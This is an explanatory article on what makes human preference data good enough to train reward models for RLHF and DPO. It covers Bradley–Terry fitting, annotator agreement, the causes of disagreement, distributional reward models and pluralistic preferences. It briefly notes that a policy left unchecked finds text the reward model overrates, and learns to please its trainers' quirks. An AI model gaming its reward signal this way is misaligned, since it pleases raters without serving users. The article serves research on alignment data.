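# What makes preference data good enough to train a reward model

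## How comparisons become a reward

To create preference data, a person reads a prompt and two responses that a language model wrote to it, and marks the better one. AI developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these choices and train chatbots on them. For much of what people ask of a chatbot (a poem, an explanation, some advice), nobody can write a rule that scores the answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like more. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns the choices into a numerical score, the reward, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well.

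The choices are noisy. In the best-known studies, two people who judged the same pair picked different responses about a quarter of the time, and carelessness explains only part of that disagreement. Many papers have studied how much noise a reward model can tolerate before the chatbot trained with it gets worse, but the question is still open. Most of these papers build on the same pipeline and formula.

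### The pipeline

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is still the clearest example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. In the first, about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. In the second, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from OpenAI's models for each of 33,000 prompts. People who do this work are called annotators, raters or labelers. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number instead of the next word.

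In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, wrote responses to 31,000 prompts for which there were no human labels at all. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm nudged the policy towards whatever scored higher. Left alone, a policy tends to find text that the reward model overrates. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model that the first stage produced:

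reward(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy generates y given x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the starting model.

Two alternatives each skip a step. Best-of-N skips training the policy. The policy writes N responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the derivation. The policy that maximizes the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives β times the log ratio of π to π₀, plus a term that is the same for both responses to a prompt and so cancels when they are compared. DPO substitutes this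 scaled log ratio for the reward and trains the policy directly on the pairs. It uses the same labels a reward model would, so any flaws in them affect DPO too.

### From a choice to a number

The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rate competitors from the results of their matches. Applied to responses A and B, it gives the chance that an annotator prefers A as

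P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The reward gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give 73% as well.

Training uses the formula to infer rewards from annotators' choices. The loss for each pair is −log P(chosen over rejected), and training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. If the annotator chose A in the example, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient on the reward gap is nearly three times as large (0.73 against 0.27), because labels that contradict the current rewards change them most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

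*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than rating competitors does. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, had rated 130 models from more than 1.7 million votes. Each model had played over 26,000 matches on average, so a few odd votes would barely change its rating. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in exactly one comparison, so there are no other votes on that response to offset a wrong label. The reward model has to learn from features of the text that recur across thousands of other pairs, and whether a wrong label does harm depends on whether similar examples correct it.

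### What the fit takes for granted

Sun and colleagues also describe a set of assumptions, any of which can fail, under which annotators would produce exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Every response has a fixed true value. An annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks the response that then looks better. For each pair, the difference between the two biases is drawn independently from the same logistic distribution.

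A fixed true value implies a single scale on which accuracy, tone, length and safety trade off against each other. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert discusses the theorem von Neumann and Morgenstern used in 1947 to justify such scales. The theorem holds for preferences that satisfy a few axioms, and Lambert concludes that essentially none of the preferences in RLHF do. People's preferences have several dimensions, shift with the framing of the question, and are sometimes circular, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also change during and after labelling, but fitting a reward model requires stable judgments, so a label from March has to mean the same as one from June.

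If each comparison is a fresh draw, its error is independent of the others. InstructGPT's rankings broke this assumption because the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses share those responses and the annotator's mood. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a ranking together, as one example. An annotator who carries the same quirk through several thousand labels creates a similar dependence that is harder to see.

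Using one distribution for every pair assumes that annotators made every comparison with equal care. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) describes an extension that relaxes this assumption by multiplying the reward gap by a "rationality coefficient". With a reward gap of 1, an annotator with a coefficient of 2 has an 88% chance of picking the better response, and one with a coefficient of 0.5 has a 62% chance. The ordinary fit sets the coefficient to 1 for everyone. The coefficient is hard to estimate because a careless annotator judging a large gap can make the same choices as a careful one judging a small gap. Researchers need some pairs with known rewards to tell the two apart.

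Training runs without any warning on data that break all of these assumptions. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the result is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed choice rates, with more weight on pairs that appear often in the data. When no scale fits those rates, the result is a compromise that depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

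### Agreement, kappa and the error rate

The simplest check on the labels is to have two annotators label the same pairs and measure inter-annotator agreement, the percentage of pairs on which their labels match. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate, unscreened group.

Two people who toss coins also agree half the time, and kappa corrects for that:

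kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With balanced labels, where each annotator picks the first response half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.23 / 0.50 = 0.46. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Correcting for chance matters most when comparing studies that use different tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI experiment, researchers choosing the best of four texts agreed only about 60% of the time. Chance agreement on that task is 25%, so kappa is 0.47, which makes them about as consistent as annotators who agree on 73% of pairs. Imbalanced labels raise chance agreement, which lowers kappa. If two annotators each call 80% of responses safe, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of only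 0.16.

Agreement also converts into an error rate, given two strong assumptions: every pair has one right answer, and each annotator misses it with the same probability e, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Agreement of 73% implies that e, the share of wrong labels, is about 16%. Even a reward model that always picked the right response would therefore match only 84% of the labels. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72.4% of its annotators' choices. If its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, the same arithmetic implies that it picked the right response about 83% of the time.

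A ceiling of 84% is the highest that 73% agreement allows. Suppose instead that annotators all get the same 46% of pairs right and toss a coin on the rest. Agreement is still 73%, but the ceiling falls to 73%, because a model can match only half of the coin tosses on average. The agreement figure can also hide shared errors, since annotators who all believe the same confidently stated falsehood will agree on the wrong label.

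The conversion fails when annotators differ in taste. Suppose that 84 annotators in 100 prefer short answers, 16 prefer long ones, and none of them makes mistakes. Two annotators chosen at random will agree 73% of the time, and the formula will report a 16% error rate, which is just the share who prefer long answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), another OpenAI study, includes a real example with two summaries of a bride-to-be's online post about dress shopping without her mother. One covered more of the post but misstated one of her worries. The other was accurate but left out most of what the post was about. Four annotators chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one, and neither group clearly made a mistake. One label per pair is not enough to distinguish error from taste. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that recovering the mix of tastes in a population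 requires rankings of three or more responses rather than pairwise choices.

### The datasets

Much of the research uses a handful of public collections:

- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic: about 170,000 pairs from conversations in which crowdworkers compared a model's replies for helpfulness or harmlessness.
- UltraFeedback: about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4 scored in place of human annotators. An AI model in this role is an AI judge.
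- HelpSteer2, from Nvidia: about 10,000 prompts with two responses each, which several people rated separately for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities.
- MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI: about 10,000 pairs with four human judgments on each.
- PRISM: ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to chatbots in conversations of their own, together with a survey of who they are.
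- PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University: pairs with one label for the more helpful response and a separate label for the safer one.
- Chatbot Arena votes: choices by visitors to the website, who put their own prompts to two unnamed models and may declare a tie.

### Four tests of "good enough"

A developer who calls preference data good enough may mean that annotators agree with each other, that the reward model predicts held-out labels, that the differences between its rewards are the right size, or that the final policy is good. Data can pass one of these tests and fail another.

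Agreement is the easiest to measure because it needs no training run. It is also easy to raise without improving the data, for example by choosing pairs in which one response is plainly awful. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that such pairs may teach a reward model about format and refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness.

Reward-model papers usually report accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning pairs kept out of training. This accuracy depends on whose labels count as correct. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on annotators whose labels weren't used in training, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6%. The small drop suggests that most of what the models had learned was common to the group. Accuracy also depends only on the sign of each reward gap, not its size. Halving all the rewards leaves accuracy unchanged but lowers the predicted 73% in the earlier example to 62%.

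The policy, though, responds to the size of the gap. Under the formula that DPO builds on, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/β). With β at 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000, and half a unit gives 148. So it matters whether the gaps are calibrated, meaning that when the reward model implies a 73% preference, about 73% of annotators do prefer that response. Two papers give reason to doubt that they are. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained reward models on MultiPref and found much the same gaps for pairs that annotators disagreed on as for pairs they agreed on. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), flipping more of the labels changed the model's confidence but, up to a point, had little effect on its accuracy. Labels that record how strongly the annotator preferred a response may help, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports better calibration with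 them.

Developers ultimately want a good policy, and none of the easier measurements guarantees one. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested this with policies that started from Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and a gold reward model whose scores served as the truth. A perfectly accurate reward model that gave the policy's responses nearly equal scores produced a worse policy than less accurate models that spread the scores out, because nearly equal scores provide only a weak training signal.

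Judging the policy is expensive and usually requires annotators again. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and annotators who had supplied none of the training data preferred them at about the same rate. The second group matters because a high score from the people who trained a model shows that the policy has learned to please them, including their quirks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with those same people.

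## Why annotators disagree with each other

Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair or the majority vote of several annotators, so no one can study the disagreement afterwards. *Diverging Preferences* released the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair and could declare a tie or prefer one response slightly or significantly. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to preferences by subtracting one response's score from the other's, counting a difference of one point as slight and anything more as significant. Their version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including contested ones that Nvidia left out of the public release.

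Annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers also measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels on the scale, so opposite strong preferences count far more than a slight preference against a tie. The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

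The share of diverging pairs rises with the number of people who label each one. If every annotator independently picked the wrong response 10% of the time, two annotators would disagree on 18% of pairs, and four would fail to all agree on 34%. So the 39% is closer than it looks to the 27% disagreement rate between two annotators in the InstructGPT study, and it doesn't by itself show that people have different tastes.

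### Ten causes

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
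| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety is a reason to hold back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or plead inability | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer the request at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
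| Errors | Mistakes that some annotators miss or excuse | 14% | 24% |

One prompt in MultiPref was "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. A HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed a command line and waited for input. Both responses followed the prompt. In a case categorized under errors, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a group in number theory. The annotators had to choose between two wrong answers, because one response named an algorithm for factoring numbers and the other named an algorithm for listing primes.

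The researchers conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that individual taste causes more of them than error does. The sample is small for such a conclusion, since with 100 pairs a figure of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Three of the researchers also tested the scheme by coding 50 new pairs from each dataset. They agreed moderately on the causes, with a kappa for naming exactly the same set of 0.59 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other.

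A bigger problem is that they coded only diverging pairs. Most responses to the same prompt differ in length or layout, whether or not those differences matter to annotators. If an annotator had clicked carelessly on the necklace pair, a coder would still have seen that one response had 356 words and the other had 53, and could reasonably have attributed the disagreement to verbosity. The table is good evidence of what annotators could have disagreed about, but weaker evidence of why any particular annotator chose as they did.

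### What reward models learn from split votes

Suppose three of four annotators choose response A. If the reward model is trained on all four labels, its average loss is lowest when it predicts a 75% chance that an annotator will choose A. Majority voting reduces the four labels to a single label for A, so the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 100%. This removes the information that annotators disagreed, which training on every label should preserve.

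*Diverging Preferences* tested this with reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to whichever response it scored higher, so 50% is the lowest possible value.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
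| Nobody opposes the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators diverge | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Annotators diverge, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

When trained on majority labels, the MultiPref model had slightly higher confidence on contested pairs than on agreed ones, and its confidence was highest where annotators had strong, opposite preferences. Training on all labels lowered confidence by 12 points on agreed pairs and 13 or 14 on contested ones, so the model's confidence still did not distinguish the two groups. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 66.3% to 64.8%. The model trained on HelpSteer2 had modestly higher confidence on agreed pairs than on contested ones, by about 3 points with majority labels and 4 with all labels.

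A plausible reason is that people disagree on one prompt about features that most of them reward on others. A reward model that has learned from thousands of pairs to give detailed, well-organized answers high scores will do the same on the necklace question. A policy trained on those scores then gets as much reward for taking a side on a contested prompt as for being right on one where everyone agrees.

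AI judges behave similarly. A judge using Chatbot Arena's prompt named a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. The researchers also examined the 50 prompts they predicted would be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to score responses to real user requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. If a developer decides that a model should refuse whenever some users would want it to, the model will score worse for refusing.

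### Predicting where people will split

With one number per response, a reward gap near zero has to stand both for "nobody cares" and for "half love it and half hate it". *Diverging Preferences* separates the two cases with a distributional reward model, which treats the reward for a response as a bell curve:

1. For each response, the model outputs a mean μ, the typical annotator's reward, and a standard deviation σ, the spread across annotators.
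2. The difference between the rewards of A and B is then also a bell curve, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ is higher when more annotators called the pair a tie, since people who find two responses alike will give them similar rewards.
3. Fixed cut-offs divide this curve into the labels that annotators could give. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything above that is a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs apply in the other direction for B.
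4. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of annotators who give that label. Training brings these shares close to the actual ones.

When the average difference between two responses is zero, how annotators are predicted to split depends on the standard deviation of that difference. If it is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If it is 3, the model predicts that only 13% will call a tie, while 31% will significantly prefer one response and another 31% will significantly prefer the other.

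To flag contested pairs, the researchers computed |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on separate data. A low value means the spread is large relative to the gap. They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

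On MultiPref, the ordinary model trained on majority labels had an AUROC of 0.458 for identifying contested pairs, worse than guessing, because its score gaps were if anything larger on those pairs. The distributional model reached 0.615, a gain of 0.16, and was just as accurate at picking the preferred response. On HelpSteer2 it gained 0.10. A variant that predicts the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores did better there, raising AUROC from 0.482 to 0.648, though its accuracy was about 2 points lower. An earlier distributional model that ignored ties and strength of preference had an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref, and its accuracy dropped to 53%. An AUROC of 0.615 is still low, so a developer who used the distributional model to set contested pairs aside would miss many of them and discard many good pairs.

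### Error, taste or a different question

Annotators disagree for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different response. If some of them made mistakes, the developer should collect more labels so that the mistakes average out. If they have different tastes or values, averaging hides a real difference, and the developer has to decide whose preferences to serve or let users choose. If they interpreted the question differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean thorough and another takes it to mean quick to read, the developer should write clearer instructions.

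Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two responses reveal only the overall balance of opinion on that pair. A 50–50 split could come from people who all waver, from two firm camps, or from people who have no preference but have to choose. All three populations produce the same data, so no statistical method can tell them apart, however many labels it has.

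Two additions to the labelling process separate them. Letting annotators decline to choose reveals the people without a preference. Showing some annotators the same pair twice reveals the firm camps, since people who waver will contradict themselves and people in a camp won't. Saravanan and colleagues derive an exact relation for this:

disagreement between different annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves = τ / 2

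τ is the variance across annotators of their stable leaning on a pair, which ranges from −1 for someone who always picks B to +1 for someone who always picks A. Suppose that different annotators disagree on 27% of pairs and the same annotator changes their answer on 15%. Stable differences between people then account for the remaining 12 percentage points, and τ averages 0.24, twice that difference.

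The relation assumes that the two answers are independent apart from the annotator's leaning. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are. The relation also works much better for a whole dataset than for a single pair. The paper tests its methods only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary labels per pair and up to 64 repeats, whereas MultiPref has four labels per pair. But a few repeats per pair, averaged over thousands of pairs, would give a usable estimate of how much of the disagreement is stable.

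Preference labels alone can't show whether annotators disagree because their tastes differ or because they understand the task differently. An annotator who thinks "helpful" means thorough will choose the longer response, and so will one who just likes long responses. A direct test would have the same people label the same pairs again under an explicit criterion, such as "choose the response that a busy reader could act on sooner". If the disagreement disappears, it came from different understandings of the task.

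Some evidence suggests that definitions alone don't produce consensus. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, gave participants a written definition of every quality they rated. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa that handles any number of annotators, was still only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity within each demographic group they examined.

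### What pairwise choices hide

A developer who knows that annotators fall into types with different tastes may still be unable to find out what those types are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this for data with one pairwise choice per annotator. Suppose half of the population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Whenever one half prefers A with probability p, the other half prefers it with probability 1 − p, so the average is 50% on every pair. The average would also be 50% if everyone chose at random, or if the opposite tastes were twice as strong.

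Comparisons among three responses can distinguish divided preferences from random choice. Suppose half of the annotators assign rewards of −2, 0 and 2 to a short, a medium and a long response, and the other half assign them in reverse. Annotators would split evenly between any two of the responses. When they choose the best of all three, the extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to three options gives the short and long responses 44% each and the medium one 12%. If annotators chose at random, each response would get a third. Stronger preferences would lower the medium response's share further, so the shares can also be used to measure how far apart the two groups are.

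Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometrics theorem to show that, in general, three-way choices identify the full mix of annotators' tastes. The theorem assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, that annotators differ only in their weights, and that the data contain enough varied comparisons. Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter in a chatbot's answer, so the result supports collecting three-way choices but doesn't guarantee that they will reveal the full mix of tastes in practice.

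Recording who gave each label also helps, since a person who likes long answers will tend to pick them across many pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues use such records to train several policies at once, one for each type of annotator. Their algorithm estimates the probability that an annotator belongs to each type, based on how well that type's current policy predicts the annotator's choices. It then retrains every policy with the labels weighted by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps. Finally, it combines the policies into one that minimizes the loss to the worst-served type.

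Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when a developer pools everyone's choices without information about the annotators, DPO ranks responses by Borda count, the share of comparisons a response would win against the alternatives in the dataset. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average reward across people. In one example, a third of users give a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third reverse the long and short values. The last third give the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The long and short summaries have the higher average reward, at 1.33 each against 1 for the medium. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against either of them, so DPO ranks it first, even though no user gives it a reward above 1.

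*The Sign Estimator* reports that the standard way of pooling annotators' preferences gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. This happens because the Bradley–Terry formula follows an S-shaped curve, so widening a reward gap from 1 to 3 raises the predicted preference by only 22 percentage points. Pooling can also produce circular preferences even when no individual annotator has them.

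The compromise also depends on the choice of alternatives. Another example from Shirali and colleagues has two equally common types of user and three responses. Raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited labels.

### More than one acceptable answer

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people which responses they would accept, whereas the studies so far ask which response people prefer. They recruited 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups and regions and wrote prompts from topics in Malaysian online discussions. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses, marked each response as acceptable or not, and gave a written reason. The paper uses the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak,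 dates from 1963.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each approved by two or more participants. Keeping only the most accepted response for each prompt made position A look dominant, with 57 wins to 36 for B and 14 for C. Counting every response that a majority approved gave 79 for A, 80 for B and 73 for C. Chua and colleagues argue that training on a single winner hides answers that are valid from a different cultural or historical standpoint.

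The 79% is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority approval. The evidence for distinct cultural standpoints therefore has to come from the written reasons. A preference label also means only that the rejected response is worse, not that it is unacceptable, and the study didn't train a reward model to test whether anything was lost. It does show that a forced choice between two responses often fails to record that people were content with both, which a developer would want to know.

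### Changing the annotators

If disagreement were only random error, it would matter little which competent annotators a developer hired. MultiPref can be used to test this because two of the four annotators on each pair were ordinary crowdworkers and two were screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels, counting ties, on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Expertise may not explain all of this difference, because two pairs of crowdworkers would sometimes choose opposite winners too. Even the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of all pairs.

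Yet crowdworkers and experts ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order. Their differences on individual pairs largely cancelled out in the averages, although Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching groups would reorder a ranking of ten models. Reward models train on individual pairs, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the two groups' labels would train similar reward models. Jha didn't train any reward models but tested three AI judges, which all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

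Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. In a regression that controlled for other characteristics, men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on ratings from one group at a time, with equal amounts of data. Training on women's ratings rather than men's made the models' text less toxic by 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings, or on white rather than Black participants' ratings, raised emotional awareness by about 5 points.

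These effects are consistent but small, and the measurement is not neutral because GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs. "More emotionally aware" means that GPT-4o-mini scored an output higher on emotional awareness, and its scores may match one group's judgments better than another's. Demographics also leave most of the disagreement unexplained. The alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women and also 0.38 among men, so people of the same gender disagreed a great deal.

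On some tasks, different groups of raters give similar answers on average. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose between actions that did or did not express a given trait. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders favoured the trait at similar rates. Groups with similar averages can still make opposite choices on particular items, but the result suggests that a more varied pool will not always produce different data.

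### Keeping or discarding the disagreement

How the developer combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they were. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings processed in five ways, and measured how far each reduced toxicity compared with the untrained model:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
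| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep the first rater's only | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Quantity may explain part of this, since keeping all 5,475 toxicity ratings of the 1,761 responses could supply about three times as many training labels as keeping one per response. Raters were unanimous on only about 260 responses. But averaging, which also leaves one label per response, did nearly as well as keeping every rating. If two raters find a response harmless and a third finds it very toxic, the third rating raises the average toxicity score but doesn't change the majority vote. Counting such objections is useful when the aim is to avoid offending people. It is less clearly useful for general helpfulness, where *Diverging Preferences* found that training on all labels did not improve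 accuracy.

The poor result for unanimous responses also bears on a theorem by Shirali and colleagues. They consider a developer who has a label from every type of user on every pair and wants the single policy with the highest average reward. They prove that any DPO-style loss guaranteed to find that policy, given enough data, can use only the pairs on which all types agree. Discarding the other pairs would do no harm with unlimited data, but in Ali and colleagues' experiment it would have removed about 85% of the responses.

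## Whether the same annotator gives the same answer twice

Some of the disagreement between annotators arises because the same person may answer differently on different occasions. To measure this, researchers show an annotator the same pair again, after enough time to forget the first answer. How often the two answers match is called test–retest agreement. Few preference datasets allow this measurement, because in most of them no annotator labels the same pair twice.

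### The same pair three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, has one of the few direct measurements of whether annotators repeat their answers. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They could rate either response much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

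| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Either | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With so few comparisons, the overall rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as changing an answer, so the other 32% includes some participants who only softened their view.

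The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs, out of 673 with a preference, where the participant had called one response much better. This probably removed the least stable labels, but about a quarter of the strong preferences also changed within three days.

Saravanan and colleagues' formula for separating stable tastes from wavering doesn't work here, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and nobody else labelled those pairs of answers. Subtracting the 32% from the 27% disagreement between InstructGPT's annotators would give a negative variance.

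People can be inconsistent even within one sitting. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. Each talked to four chatbots side by side, ranked the four conversations, and rated each from 0 to 100. The top-ranked conversation also had the highest rating in 68.8% of trials, where guessing would give 25%. Excluding ties, the rankings and ratings agreed on the order of any two conversations about 78% of the time.

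The same participants were much steadier about their general views. In 2023 they each wrote a short statement of how an AI model should behave, and two years later 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But agreeing with one's own words is easier than reproducing a judgment, and 47% edited the statement when they had the chance.

Annotators seem to repeat their own labels more consistently when a task has a fairly definite answer than when they judge which response is better, although the studies cited here used different people and different texts. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles into topics twice, and the two sets of labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80. For a choice between two responses, 68% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.36. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity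 Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high stability when annotators rated how similar two responses were, even with the order reversed on the repeat.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* to argue that some labels don't record a preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often work out a preference only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. The same person may choose one option over another and then score the rejected option higher.

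Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer, each of which calls for a different response:

- Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it. Developers should exclude these answers or give them less weight.
- Constructed preference: the annotator forms a judgment on the spot, and might form a different one if something else stood out. Developers should improve the question and interpret the answers cautiously.
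- Measurement artifact: the annotator misreads the response or misunderstands the scale. Developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- Genuine preference: the answer reflects the annotator's real values or tastes, even if these aren't fully settled. Developers should train on it.

They looked for these in real data from PRISM. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) explain that participants scored each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings because they capture how strongly someone likes a response, but acknowledged that a slider is more demanding than a comparison and adds some noise.

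Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then paired prompts from the same participant whose lists were nearly identical (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match), and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. By this definition, 136 of the 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

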